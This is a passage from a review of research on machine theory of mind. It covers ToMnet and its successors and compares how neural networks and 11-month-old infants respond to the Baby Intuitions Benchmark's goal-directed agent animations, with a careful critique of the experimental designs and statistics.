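Before seeing anything, the observer gives each action a probability of 20%. After seeing one move left, it gives another left move a probability of 96% if α is 0.01, because nearly every agent with that α repeats one action, but only 25% if α is 3.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents for each value of α, and the networks' predictions closely followed the ideal ones. A ToMnet trained on one type of agent made worse predictions about another type. One trained on a mixture of the two extreme types learned to infer an agent's type from its behavior.

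These networks had learned that individuals have habits of movement. In a toy-swap test, such a network would respond in the opposite way to Woodward's infants, because after eight moves to the left it would predict another move to the left, wherever the toys were. The expectation that agents pursue objects is therefore not built into ToMnet's architecture, and any ToMnet that has it learned it from its training data.

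The next agents had goals. Each strongly preferred one of the four objects, lost a little reward with every move, and planned the best route. Given one past episode, ToMnet predicted the agent's next action, the object it would eventually consume and its likely path in a new maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that these predictions qualitatively matched the agent's behaviour. In another version, ToMnet received only single moves from up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved with more moves. Even with no past episodes, it predicted behaviour that made sense for any of these agents, such as moving out of corners. If walls enclosed the agent with only one object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would consume that object.

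This is goal attribution by the standard of the toy-swap test, because the objects were in new places in every maze. But every goal-seeking agent in training pursued objects rather than places, so the researchers had set the prior odds in favour of objects about as high as possible.

In another experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues penalised movement so heavily for 20% of the agents that these generally took the closest object, whatever it was. Suppose these agents always do this, while the others, which have strong preferences, do it about a quarter of the time, when their favourite happens to be closest. If an observer sees an agent take the closest object, the two explanations are then about equally probable, because 0.2 × 1 equals 0.8 × 0.25. If the agent instead walks past a near object to reach a distant one, only a preference explains it.

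When an agent had made a long detour to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go to the orange object from any starting square. When the agent had made a short trip to the green one, ToMnet generally predicted that it would go to a nearby object. The network had therefore not simply learned that agents return to the object they consumed before. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare this to children's reasoning about costs and rewards, but they did not compare ToMnet's predictions with human judgements, so their study did not test the resemblance to infants.

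### Agents with limited sight

Rabinowitz and colleagues then replaced the planners with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. These agents had to reach a marked square, the subgoal, before consuming their preferred object. Some were blind, some saw a window of 5 by 5 squares around themselves but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and made predictions about 120 others. The table gives its losses on the new agents, where lower is better.

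| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Object consumed | Future positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction network alone | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character network | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental-state network | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| With both, but another agent's character embedding | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

A loss of 0.73 means that ToMnet typically gave the agent's actual move a probability of about 48%, compared with 33% for the prediction network alone. Giving all five actions equal probability would give a loss of 1.61, and ToMnet did worse than that when it had the wrong agent's embedding. The full network clearly relied on its summary of the individual agent, especially to predict the object.

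An agent that can't see the whole maze can be wrong about it, so Rabinowitz and colleagues were able to build a version of the Sally-Anne test, the best-known test of theory of mind. In the original, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say she will look in the basket.

In the maze, an agent with memory passes its preferred blue object on the way to the subgoal. When it arrives, the four objects may swap places. If this happens within the agent's view, the agent becomes much less likely to turn back towards the old location. If it happens out of view, the agent's next move doesn't change. ToMnet sees the whole maze, including swaps that the agent misses, and the test is whether it nevertheless predicts that the agent will turn back. The measure is the relative drop in the probability of a move to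 the left, where the blue object used to be:

Drop = [π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)] / π(left | no swap)

ToMnet predicted a large drop for swaps near the agent and a small drop for distant ones, which matched the agents' actual behavior. Rabinowitz and colleagues found the same pattern when they sampled ordinary mazes instead of designing them by hand, although ToMnet distinguished less sharply between near and distant swaps and somewhat overestimated the effect of distant ones. ToMnet also correctly predicted that agents who missed a swap would correct their course later.

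"Recognizes false beliefs" therefore means that ToMnet's prediction of an agent's next move changes little when something changes out of the agent's sight. ToMnet could achieve this without representing beliefs, because a rule such as "the next move depends on the path so far and on the squares nearby" would produce much the same result. The best evidence for something richer comes from a mixed population, in which some agents saw an area of 3 by 3 squares and others up to 9 by 9. ToMnet adjusted its predictions to each agent's range of sight, which it had to infer from past behaviour, so it must have represented something like how far each agent sees. This is still less than representing what the agent believes.

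A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) replicated the core experiments with a variant called ToMnet-N. It attributes the variant's success mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which were false-belief scenarios. An earlier control by Rabinowitz and colleagues weakens this explanation. They trained ToMnet on episodes without swaps, and its results were qualitatively the same.

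That control is impressive, but it doesn't show what ToMnet learned. If objects never move during training, the rules "the agent returns to where it saw the object" and "the agent goes to where the object is" fit the training data equally well whenever the agent has seen the object. Something in the design or training made ToMnet favour the first rule, but the experiment doesn't identify what. The comparison with infants is also uncertain. Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024), in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the best-known false-belief experiment with infants has replicated poorly.

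Rabinowitz and colleagues also extended ToMnet to predict agents' beliefs explicitly. They trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. ToMnet succeeded, but its training used the agents' reported beliefs as labels. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely have such direct access to what others believe.

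### What the training supplied

ToMnet was trained only on agents, so its training did not require it to distinguish agents from devices, the distinction that Orseau and colleagues formalized. Gurney and colleagues argue that the training itself prompts ToMnet to attend to agents, so that the network "only knows one type of question", namely what the agent will do next. Rabinowitz and colleagues list the difference between animate and inanimate things among what they did not test. ToMnet did learn to tell blind agents from sighted ones without labels, so it could probably learn to tell agents from rolling balls if its training included both. But training only on goal-seekers would not teach it to treat a ball differently, so it would fail the control that Woodward ran with rods and claws.

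ToMnet also has a considerable head start because its design reserves a place for the agent's character. A generic predictor would have to learn that the figure in one scene is the same individual as in the last, and that something about it stays constant, whereas ToMnet has both assumptions built in. Its design also compresses all information about the past into a few numbers. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, if the agent's preference shows in both the past and the current episodes, a ToMnet that predicts as well as possible must encode that preference in those numbers.

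The design doesn't specify what the character network's numbers should describe. They described action frequencies for the random agents and preferences for the goal-seekers. *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) applied the idea to complex deterministic machines. The numbers can describe whatever stays constant about an individual system, and the data determine whether that is a goal. The experiments also don't show that a separate character network is necessary. Removing it made predictions worse, but it also removed the past episodes. A fair comparison would give the same episodes to a single undivided network, and Rabinowitz and colleagues do not report one.

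Another weakness is that the test agents closely resembled the training agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained many reinforcement-learning agents from different random starting points, kept the most successful, and divided them at random into training and test groups. They also produced the four preferences artificially by changing which object appeared to the agent as which, so one network could serve as both an agent that preferred blue and an agent that preferred pink. Good predictions about the test group therefore show that ToMnet can handle new individuals of a familiar kind. Its predictions were worse for unfamiliar kinds of random agents, though an ideal observer with the wrong prior would also do worse. In *Mind the gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that narrow tasks allow networks to succeed through shortcuts, and that this can explain many findings on theory of mind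 in deep learning. They recommend more open-ended environments and closer study of what the networks represent.

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports Jara-Ettinger's objection that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a 6-month-old. An infant learning this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The total matches the 2 million batches of 16 examples on which Rabinowitz and colleagues trained most of their networks. They had not tuned the design systematically, so fewer examples might have been enough. The objection makes it unlikely that infants learn as ToMnet does, but it doesn't count against the idea that prediction can produce the expectation.

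### Successors with and without the slot

Most of ToMnet's successors keep a separate summary of the agent. Mao and colleagues describe several, including ToMnet-G, which has also been tested on the infant-inspired AGENT benchmark. Another, Trait-ToM, represents the summary as temporary changes to the network's weights instead of a list of numbers, but the summary serves the same function.

*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) applies the idea to a simulated kitchen where two agents cook and serve soup. The observer is now a member of the team and sees only part of the scene. ToMCAT keeps the character and mental-state networks and adds a second model that uses the embeddings from both to plan the observer's actions. Its training data came from seven types of agent, such as cooks, servers and followers, paired in 21 teams.

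ToMCAT earned an average task reward of 23.5 when it had past episodes of its teammate, with each delivered soup worth 20. A version that knew its own role but had no embeddings of its teammate earned 14.2, and pairs of agents that had trained together earned 42.0. When ToMCAT could observe an unfamiliar teammate only during the game, its reward fell to 12.5, no better than that of the version without embeddings. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the drop came partly because training had always supplied four past episodes. ToMCAT is also further from spontaneous acquisition than ToMnet, because the researchers directly teach it what its teammates want. Its training labels include whether the teammate's reward for each event, such as picking up an onion, is positive, negative or zero.

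*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024) describes a model without a character network. A single network receives a maze and up to five of an actor's recent steps, and predicts the actor's target, next action and next position. One version also predicts the actor's belief, which is the probability the actor assigns to each possible location of the target. The labels come from self-observation, on the idea that a learner knows its own goals and beliefs while it acts and can use them to learn how goals and beliefs show in behaviour. This recalls the mitten experiments with infants.

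The target appears with three decoys, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. For each condition, the table shows both versions' accuracy at the amount of training where beliefs helped most, so the comparison favors the belief version.

| Test scenes | Training mazes | Without beliefs | With beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scenes | 25 | 67.6% | 69.5% |
| Actor cannot see the target | 15 | 51.1% | 58.2% |
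| Decoys in line with the visible target | 120 | 43.8% | 56.7% |

Learning about beliefs helped most when the actor was searching or when several objects lay in the same direction. The overall benefit was small, and it shrank again with much more training. Bianco and colleagues attribute the benefit to the shared part of the network, which is less likely to fit chance patterns in a small data set because it must support both predictions. They call this a synergy between intentions and beliefs. But they compared only networks with and without the belief output, so they showed that learning about beliefs can help a network predict targets, but did not test whether learning about targets helps it predict beliefs.

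They also tested the network on actors unlike those in its training. Accuracy held up fairly well for actors that planned less thoroughly or moved faster, but dropped for slower actors and the poorest planners. These results partly answer the complaint about familiar test agents, although all the actors still searched for a target in the same kind of maze.

Removing the slot introduced two limitations, however. The "self" that the network observes is a planning program with explicit goals and beliefs, which serve as training labels. The training therefore assumes the self-understanding that Woo and colleagues said such accounts need to explain. The network also has no access to earlier episodes. It can infer where an actor is heading now, but it couldn't take the toy-swap test, which requires using familiarization trials to learn which toy the actor wants.

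## Infants and networks tested on the same videos

ToMnet keeps a summary of an agent's past episodes, so researchers can run a toy-swap test on a network with the same design. Gandhi and colleagues built three networks of this kind and tested them on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, or BIB. They based the tests on infant experiments and kept the animations simple enough to show to infants. Stojnić and colleagues then tested 11-month-olds on some of the same animations and compared their responses with the networks'.

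### The tests

The animations show a 10 by 10 grid from above. The agent is a coloured shape with no eyes or limbs, the objects are other coloured shapes, and the walls are black bars. Each episode has eight familiarization trials, in which the agent behaves consistently, and then one test trial with either an expected or an unexpected outcome. Because a program generates the scenes, Gandhi and colleagues could make 1,000 episodes for each task and control the layouts. For example, the preferred object isn't consistently nearer to the agent or farther from it than the other object.

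| Task | Familiarization trials | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | The agent goes to the same one of two objects, which stay in roughly the same places | After the objects swap places, it goes to the same object | After the swap, it goes to the other object, in the old place |
| Multi-agent | The agent goes to the same one of two objects, wherever they are | A new agent goes to the other object | The familiar agent goes to the other object |
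| Inaccessible goal | As in the multi-agent task | Walls enclose the preferred object, and the agent goes to the other one | Both objects are within reach, and the agent goes to the other one |
| Efficient path | The agent goes around a wall to an object | With the wall gone or moved, it takes the shortest path | It makes a needless detour |
| Irrational agent | One agent goes around a wall, while another takes the same path with no wall there | The agent that made needless detours makes another | The agent that had been efficient makes a needless detour |
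| Instrumental action | The agent uses a key to remove a green barrier around an object, then goes to the object | With the barrier gone or out of the way, it goes straight to the object | It goes to the key anyway |

The preference task, which Stojnić and colleagues call the goal-directed task, is Woodward's toy swap with a moving shape instead of a hand. The agent always starts from the same square, and the test trial uses the same object positions as one of the familiarization trials, with the objects swapped.

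The efficient-path task is a version of the jumping-circle experiment. In some of the unexpected videos, the agent exactly repeats a path from familiarization. In others, it follows an inefficient path that takes as long as the efficient path in the paired video, so that duration doesn't distinguish the two.

The instrumental task also has a stricter version, in which the agent goes to the key in both videos but the barrier blocks the object only in the expected one. An observer who thinks agents always head straight for the object will find both videos equally surprising.

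The label "expected" is too strong for some of these tasks. Nothing in the multi-agent task suggests that a new agent will want the object that the familiar agent ignored. Gandhi and colleagues claim only that this should be less surprising than seeing the familiar agent abandon its preference. The two videos also show different scenes, so a network could have a larger error on one for reasons unrelated to goals, such as the new agent's shape being harder to draw. The paired videos in the preference and efficient-path tasks are much more alike, so a difference in surprise is easier to interpret.

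### How 11-month-olds responded

Stojnić and colleagues picked the clearest examples of each task. In the preference videos, both objects were the same distance from the agent at test. Infants watched at home over Zoom while their caretakers kept their eyes closed. An experimenter who did not know which video was playing recorded when the infant was looking. Each video froze when the agent reached an object, and the last frame stayed on the screen until the infant had looked away for two seconds or a minute had passed. A second observer recoded 48 of the sessions and agreed almost perfectly with the first.

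In Experiment 1, Stojnić and colleagues tested 26 infants on only the preference and efficient-path tasks, with 24 sessions of each. The infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in both tasks (p = .040 and p = .016, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if infants had no expectation). The researchers registered the design and analysis of Experiment 2 in advance. They tested 58 infants in 288 sessions, with 47 to 49 sessions per task, and 32 of the infants completed all six tasks.

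| Task in Experiment 2 | Which outcome infants looked at longer | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | Unexpected | .049 |
| Efficient path | Unexpected | .008 |
| Inefficient agent | No reliable difference, leaning towards unexpected | .119 |
| Multi-agent | No reliable difference, leaning towards expected | .071 |
| Inaccessible goal | No difference | .891 |
| Instrumental action | No difference | .853 |

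The p-value for the preference result is only just below the usual threshold of .05. If infants had no expectations, six tests would still produce at least one p-value below .05 about a quarter of the time. But Experiment 1 and Woodward both found the same effect, so it is probably real.

If so, this takes considerable abstraction. The infants had only eight short trials to get used to the overhead view and to shapes with nothing like a face or hand. They also seem to have treated the walls as blocking movement but not sight. Otherwise, they would have had little reason to expect an agent to head efficiently for an object on the far side of a wall.

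Stojnić and colleagues suggest a separate explanation for each of the other results. In the multi-agent task, the new agent first appears in the expected outcome, and infants may have looked longer just because the agent was new. Earlier experiments that found agent-specific expectations avoided this by showing the new agent in both outcomes.

In the inaccessible-goal task, the arrangement of walls changes between familiarization and test. Infants may have treated the new arrangement as a new place, where the agent might not want the same object, or they may have found the enclosed object surprising in itself. The walls also change in the efficient-path task, but there infants did expect the agent to act efficiently. Both results make sense if infants expect agents to act efficiently anywhere but associate a preference with the place where they saw it.

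In the instrumental task, infants may not have understood what the key does. Previous studies used tools that infants already knew, such as a cloth that brings a toy within reach when pulled, or let the infants try the tool first. In an earlier version of the paper, Stojnić and colleagues reported that 21 of the 48 infants had habituated during familiarization, meaning that their looking time had fallen to half its initial level. These infants did look longer when the agent went to the unnecessary key (7.14 seconds against 5.25). The other 27 looked longer when it went straight to the object (10.00 seconds against 8.83). The researchers divided the infants this way after seeing the data, so the result is only suggestive, but eight trials may have been too few for the other infants to habituate to such a complicated display.

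### Whether infants distinguish inefficient agents

The inefficient-agent task that infants took differs from the benchmark's irrational-agent task. The benchmark compares two agents making the same needless detour, one of which had been efficient before. The infants watched a single agent that had always made needless detours, and the test compared trials where it took an efficient path with trials where it took another inefficient one.

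Earlier experiments gave conflicting results about what infants expect here. Gergely and colleagues found that infants had no expectation about a circle that had jumped for no reason, while Liu and Spelke found that infants expect efficiency even from a previously inefficient agent if a new obstacle appears. Stojnić and colleagues reported in the earlier version of their paper that infants' expectations might depend on which agent they saw first. The table gives average looking times in seconds.

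| Infants who first saw | Efficient agent: efficient path | Efficient agent: inefficient path | Inefficient agent: efficient path | Inefficient agent: inefficient path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The efficient agent (23 infants) | 7.89 | 11.51 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| The inefficient agent (22 infants) | 7.74 | 9.24 | 8.32 | 11.05 |

The infants who met the efficient agent first were surprised when it became inefficient, but hardly reacted when the inefficient agent made another detour. The infants who met the inefficient agent first were surprised in both cases. Perhaps seeing the efficient agent first helped infants recognize that the other one was different. This comparison was also unplanned, and the groups were small.

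Averaged over both groups, infants looked at the inefficient path 2.6 seconds longer if the agent had been efficient and 1.5 seconds longer if it had not. Stojnić and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two tasks (p = .484). They conclude that infants expect agents to act efficiently by default, even when they have not seen the agent do so.

This complicates the efficient-path result. The inefficient agent plays the same role as the control in the jumping-circle experiment, but here the control condition produced a similar pattern to the main one, so infants may simply have looked longer at roundabout paths. That is less likely given that both paths took the same time and, for some infants, a new obstacle at test meant that both paths curved. In the inefficient-agent task, infants responded about the same with and without that obstacle (p = .872). The default expectation is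 therefore the better explanation, though the evidence for it is weaker here than in the original experiments.

The results of the other tasks also don't establish that infants lack the expectations behind them. Suppose the true effect in each task were 0.29 standard deviations, the average that Kunin and colleagues found. If the difference between an infant's two looking times varies about as much as looking times do, a sample of 48 infants would give a p-value below .05 only about half the time. A sample of infants with all six expectations would then pass only three of the tests on average. The near-zero differences for the inaccessible goal and the key do suggest that these videos produced little surprise, but other videos might produce more.

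### The networks and their training

The infants saw only the familiarization trials and the test. The networks first trained on 28,000 other episodes, which Gandhi and colleagues provided to make up for the networks' lack of experience with grids, walls and moving shapes. These episodes include only expected outcomes, so a network can't learn from labelled examples what a surprising video looks like.

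| Training task | Episodes | What happens | What is different in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single object | 10,000 | The agent travels to the only object, around any walls | There are two objects, or the walls change |
| Preference without navigation | 10,000 | The agent starts beside two objects and always picks the same one | The objects are farther away |
| Several agents | 4,000 | The agent starts beside one object, and another agent takes over partway through | There are two objects, and the new agent appears only in the test trial |
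| Agent behind a barrier | 4,000 | The agent uses a key to let itself out, then goes to an object | The barrier encloses the object instead of the agent |

No training episode shows an agent travelling across the grid to one of two objects. A network learns about travel from scenes with one object and about preferences from scenes with almost no travel, and it has to combine the two to pass the preference test. Gandhi and colleagues designed the training this way to test whether networks had learned something abstract. Rabinowitz and colleagues, by contrast, had tested ToMnet on new agents in the same kinds of mazes it was trained on.

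The training also does little to make a network use the familiarization trials. Gandhi and colleagues note that only the preference episodes require them. In the other episodes, a network can predict the test trial well from what is on the screen. Even in the preference episodes, the agent reaches its object within a few steps, so knowing its preference improves the prediction in only a few frames.

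All three networks compress the familiarization trials into a summary of the agent, 16 or 32 numbers long, and combine this with the current frame to predict what comes next. They differ in how they process the familiarization trials and in what they predict:

- **BC-MLP** predicts the agent's next movement, an approach called behavioural cloning (BC). It takes randomly chosen moments from familiarization, each consisting of a frame and the agent's movement, processes them one at a time and averages the results. It therefore has no information about their order.
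- **BC-RNN** also predicts the next movement, but it uses a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes the moments of each trial in order and carries information forward from one to the next.
- **Video-RNN** processes the frames in order, without being given the agent's movements, and predicts every pixel of the next frame. It has to work out for itself which part of the picture is the agent.

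Video-RNN is the closest of the three to a generic predictor, but like the others it is still an agent-trained one.

All three did well on training episodes that Gandhi and colleagues had held back. In the preference episodes, for example, the two BC networks' predictions of a movement were typically off by about three pixels in a frame 200 pixels wide. The table below gives their pairwise accuracy on the tests, in percent.

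| Test | Video-RNN | BC-RNN | BC-MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | 47.6 | 48.3 | 26.3 |
| Multi-agent | 50.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| Efficient path: familiar path repeated | 99.2 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Efficient path: equal durations | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Irrational agent | 50.1 | 56.5 | 73.8 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental: barrier out of the way | 77.0 | 78.2 | 55.2 |
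| Instrumental: barrier blocks the object in one video | 62.9 | 56.8 | 47.1 |

### What the errors reveal

BC-MLP scored 26.3% on the preference task, too far below the 50% chance level to be the result of guessing. In nearly three quarters of the pairs, its prediction error was lower when the agent returned to the old place than when the agent followed the old object. The model had learned to predict that agents pursue places, whereas infants expect them to pursue objects.

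Gandhi and colleagues find this surprising, because objects appeared in varied positions throughout training, and only an object's identity, not its position, could predict which one the agent would choose. They suggest that this result arose because the preferred object stays in about the same place during familiarization. BC-MLP's averaging of the agent's movements may have contributed. If the agent keeps moving up and to the left, for example, that direction will dominate the average, and averaging discards which movement came last and brought the agent to the object.

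BC-RNN and Video-RNN scored close to 50% on the preference task, but instead of guessing, they predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the nearer object. This shortcut gives a score near chance because Gandhi and colleagues made sure that the preferred object was not consistently the nearer one. Scenes with a single object may have encouraged this shortcut, since the nearest object in them is always the goal.

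The networks had learned something about preferences. In training scenes with two objects beside the agent, Video-RNN sometimes produced a blurred agent near each object, with the stronger image near the one the agent preferred. Gandhi and colleagues think the recurrent networks may have failed to extract the preference from the longer trials in the test because they had trained on very short ones.

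This explains the multi-agent scores. A network that bases its predictions on distance has no expectation about the familiar agent's preference, so it cannot treat the new agent differently on that basis.

All three networks scored above 90% on efficient paths. Video-RNN also scored 98.5% on the repeated paths when Gandhi and colleagues replaced the shapes with new ones, so it had not simply memorized how particular shapes move. But when they rendered the same scenes in three dimensions, seen at an angle, and trained a new copy of the network on such videos, the new copy scored only 66.3%. They think a network that predicts pixels has difficulty following movement in depth. If so, Video-RNN's success with the flat animations depended partly on a view in which the shortest path on the grid is also the shortest path on the screen.

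The irrational-agent scores show that the networks' expectation of efficiency depended little on the agent's past. A score near 50% means that needless detours were about as surprising from an agent that had always made them as from one that never had. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the networks expected efficiency even from agents that had shown none. This is to be expected, since every agent in the training data was efficient. BC-MLP distinguished the two agents somewhat better, at 73.8%.

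Stojnić and colleagues tested the same three designs on the infants' version of the task and came to a different conclusion. They report that the networks did not expect efficiency from previously inefficient agents. According to the earlier version of the paper, the networks were more surprised when such an agent took an efficient path than when it took an inefficient one. Both conclusions can hold because they rest on different comparisons. Gandhi and colleagues kept the path the same and varied the agent's history, while the infants' version keeps the history the same and varies the path. A network could be equally surprised by both agents' detours and still be more surprised when the inefficient agent takes an efficient path. The networks had no experience of inefficient agents, so they may have summarized this one too poorly to predict any path well. Nobody has tested this explanation,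 so it isn't yet safe to say what these networks expect of an inefficient agent.

The high scores on the inaccessible-goal and instrumental tasks have simpler explanations. In both inaccessible-goal videos, the agent goes to the object it had previously ignored. Stojnić and colleagues point out that a network may have learned only that agents go to objects and that walls block the way. This is enough to predict where the agent will go when only one object is within reach, so the network's prediction error is lower than when both are. Even so, Video-RNN often predicted that the agent would go to the enclosed object.

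In the instrumental task, when there is no barrier, a network can get nearly every pair right by expecting the agent to go straight to the object, which explains the scores of 98.8% and above. This rule doesn't help when the agent goes to the key in both videos and only the barrier's position determines whether it needs to. Scores on those pairs fall to between 47.1% and 62.9%, so none of the networks had reliably learned what the key was for.

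### Correct answers and infants' answers

Gandhi and colleagues took their "correct" answers from earlier research on infants, but some of that research involved older infants and very different displays. The inaccessible-goal task, for example, draws on an experiment with 16-month-olds, who expected a person to reach into a container without a lid rather than one with a lid. When Stojnić and colleagues tested 11-month-olds on the benchmark's videos, the infants' responses matched the designers' answers in two of the six tasks.

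In the other four tasks, a network can therefore be correct without resembling the infants. All three networks favoured the designers' answer in the inaccessible-goal task, where infants looked about equally long at both outcomes. In the multi-agent task, a network that got every pair right would be less like the infants than one that scored 50%, because the infants' looking times slightly favoured the opposite answer.

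Hein and Diepold (2023) make a similar point about inefficient agents in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*. Their network, a video transformer, scored only 29.5% on the irrational-agent task, which they consider closer to the infants' responses than a high score would be. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a program with the concept of a goal built in, which scored 96.6% on the same task. Unlike the infants, it reliably distinguished between the two agents. However, infants never saw the benchmark's version of this task, so the comparison is indirect. Their extra looking was also slightly greater for the efficient agent, the direction the designers intended. A score near 50% probably matches the infants better than either 29.5% or 96.6%.

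Stojnić and colleagues also measured the resemblance between infants and networks directly. They converted looking times and surprise scores into standard deviations from the average for each task. They then compared the infants' mean score for the unexpected outcome, z_infants, with each network's, z_network, over the six tasks:

Error = √[ Σ (z_network − z_infants)² / 6 ]

The error was 0.297 for Video-RNN, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP. For comparison, an imaginary observer that scored zero in every task, meaning that it found both outcomes equally surprising, had an error of 0.143. This was less than half the error of the best network, so by this measure an observer with no expectations was more like the infants than any of the networks were.

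The result is less damaging than it sounds because the measure heavily favours an observer without expectations. When z_network is zero, the formula gives the typical size of the infants' scores, so 0.143 means that the infants' preferences were small compared with the variation in their looking times. The measure penalizes a network for having stronger preferences than the infants, even if they go in the right direction. Suppose infants scored 0.2 in two tasks and zero in the other four, and a network scored 0.5 in the same two tasks and zero in the rest. The network would have the same pattern of expectations as the infants, only stronger, but its error would be 0.173, compared with 0.115 for the observer without expectations.

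Stojnić and colleagues report that the networks favoured efficient paths in the efficient-path task even more strongly than infants did. The formula penalizes the networks for this, although it is the task where they and the infants agree most closely. Infants' looking times are noisy because infants get tired, distracted or bored, and networks do not. A fairer measure would compare the direction of each preference, or rescale the scores before comparing them.

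The direction of surprise in the preference task is better evidence that the networks differ from infants. Infants expected the agent to follow the object, BC-MLP expected it to return to the place, and the other two networks expected neither. The objects in the infants' videos were equally far from the agent, so a shortcut based on which object was nearer cannot explain these results. Stojnić and colleagues ran five copies of each network with different random starting points and got consistent results on the full benchmark, so the difference is not due to an unusual set of videos. BC-RNN's failure is less informative than the others because its error on the preference training episodes in this study was about ten times BC-MLP's, so it may not have learned about preferences.

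Looking time and prediction error also measure somewhat different things. An infant can keep looking at the frozen final frame and find the outcome odd in hindsight, even if she predicted nothing while the agent was moving. A network's surprise score comes entirely from its predictions as the video plays. Some of the infants' success might therefore reflect an ability to make sense of an action afterwards, which these networks had no opportunity to show.

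### Eight videos and eleven months

Infants needed eight familiarization trials to form an expectation about a shape on a grid, while the networks failed after training on thousands of episodes. Gandhi and colleagues describe this as a potentially striking difference between minds and machines, but the infants also had eleven months of experience with people, pets and objects. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day has had more than 3,000 hours of experience by then. Hein and Diepold report that BIB episodes last up to two minutes, so all 28,000 training episodes last at most about 930 hours, and they show little except shapes moving to other shapes.

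Infants and networks therefore had to generalize in different ways. The infants had to apply what they knew about people, or whatever concept of agents they were born with, to a display unlike anything they had seen, while the networks had to apply what they had learned from some animations to similar-looking ones that combined familiar elements differently. The infants' task seems harder, but they also had far more varied experience to draw on. The networks' failure is good evidence that this training set was not enough for these three designs, but much weaker evidence about whether prediction could produce the expectation from richer data.

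Gandhi and colleagues invite researchers to train networks on other material before the 28,000 episodes, which they did not intend to be a network's only source of knowledge. Two of BIB's designers also worked on a follow-up, *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (2024), in which Li, Yasuda and colleagues acknowledge that artificial videos can't match the interactive experience from which infants learn. They suggest more realistic training data, and mention recordings from infants' head-mounted cameras as one attempt to capture what infants see.

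Nobody has run the opposite experiment, giving infants a longer introduction to BIB's animations, comparable to the networks' training. The infants who had grown used to the key and barrier before the test were the ones who looked longer when the agent fetched a key it did not need, so unfamiliarity with the display may explain some of the tasks in which infants showed no expectation.

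## Later networks trained on the same videos

The three baseline networks may have failed the preference test because the training animations were inadequate, or because the networks were badly designed for learning from them. Two later studies help separate these explanations because they used the same animations with different networks. Hein and Diepold trained a transformer on the videos, while Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, trained their network on descriptions of what each frame contains. Hein and Diepold's transformer usually passes the preference test, so a network can learn from these animations that agents pursue objects. But it fails other tests on which Bortoletto and colleagues' network does well, and that network fails the preference test.

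### A transformer for long animations

Transformers rely on attention, which compares pieces of the input in pairs and lets each piece draw information from the ones most relevant to it. Attention seems well suited to BIB, where a network has to relate an agent to the objects around it. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of pieces, so researchers usually train video transformers on clips of 7 to 10 seconds, while BIB episodes can last two minutes.

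Hein and Diepold made the problem manageable by having their network ignore most of the picture. The network divides each frame into a grid of 21 by 21 patches and describes each patch with 32 numbers, two of which give its position. It then keeps only the three patches that have changed most since the previous frame. This loses little information, because only the agent and the green barrier ever cause changes. It also directs the network towards the agent without requiring a concept of an agent. The rule would work less well in ordinary footage, where the three most changed patches might show leaves moving in the wind.

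The network then applies attention in three stages:

1. It compares the first frame of the test trial with the patches kept from each familiarization trial, and averages the results over the trials.
2. It relates the parts of this average to one another.
3. It combines the result with the patches from the test trial so far.

From this it predicts both where the agent will be next, as a map over the 21 by 21 grid, and what the next frame will look like. The training loss adds the two errors, with a constant λ that puts them on the same scale:

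L = error in the agent's position + λ × error in the next frame

Hein and Diepold included the second term because transformers may otherwise ignore which agent is which, and found that it improved results on tasks like preference. The surprise score uses only the position error. Unlike Video-RNN, the network gets some help from being trained on positions, because the correct answers identify which shape is the agent.

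The transformer has about 772,000 parameters, fewer than either behavioural-cloning baseline, so its better results are not due to size. The table shows its average pairwise accuracy over five copies, with the mean error over all frames as the surprise score. The last column shows how infants responded.

| Task | Video transformer, mean error | Infants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | 82.1% | Looked longer at the unexpected outcome |
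| Multi-agent | 49.1% | Leaned towards the expected outcome |
| Inaccessible goal | 89.8% | No difference |
| Efficient path | 98.3% | Looked longer at the unexpected outcome |
| Inefficient agent | 29.5% | Seemed to expect efficiency whatever the agent's past |
| Instrumental action | 92.6% | No difference |

The preference score matters most because none of the baselines had reached 50%. To investigate it, Hein and Diepold removed one patch at a time from the familiarization input and measured how much the network's preference changed. In 52.6% of cases, the most influential patch came from the last two frames of a familiarization trial. The agent arrives at its object in those frames, so the network's preference probably depended on which object the agent had reached. The network did almost as well with one familiarization trial as with eight, which makes sense because all eight show the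 same choice.

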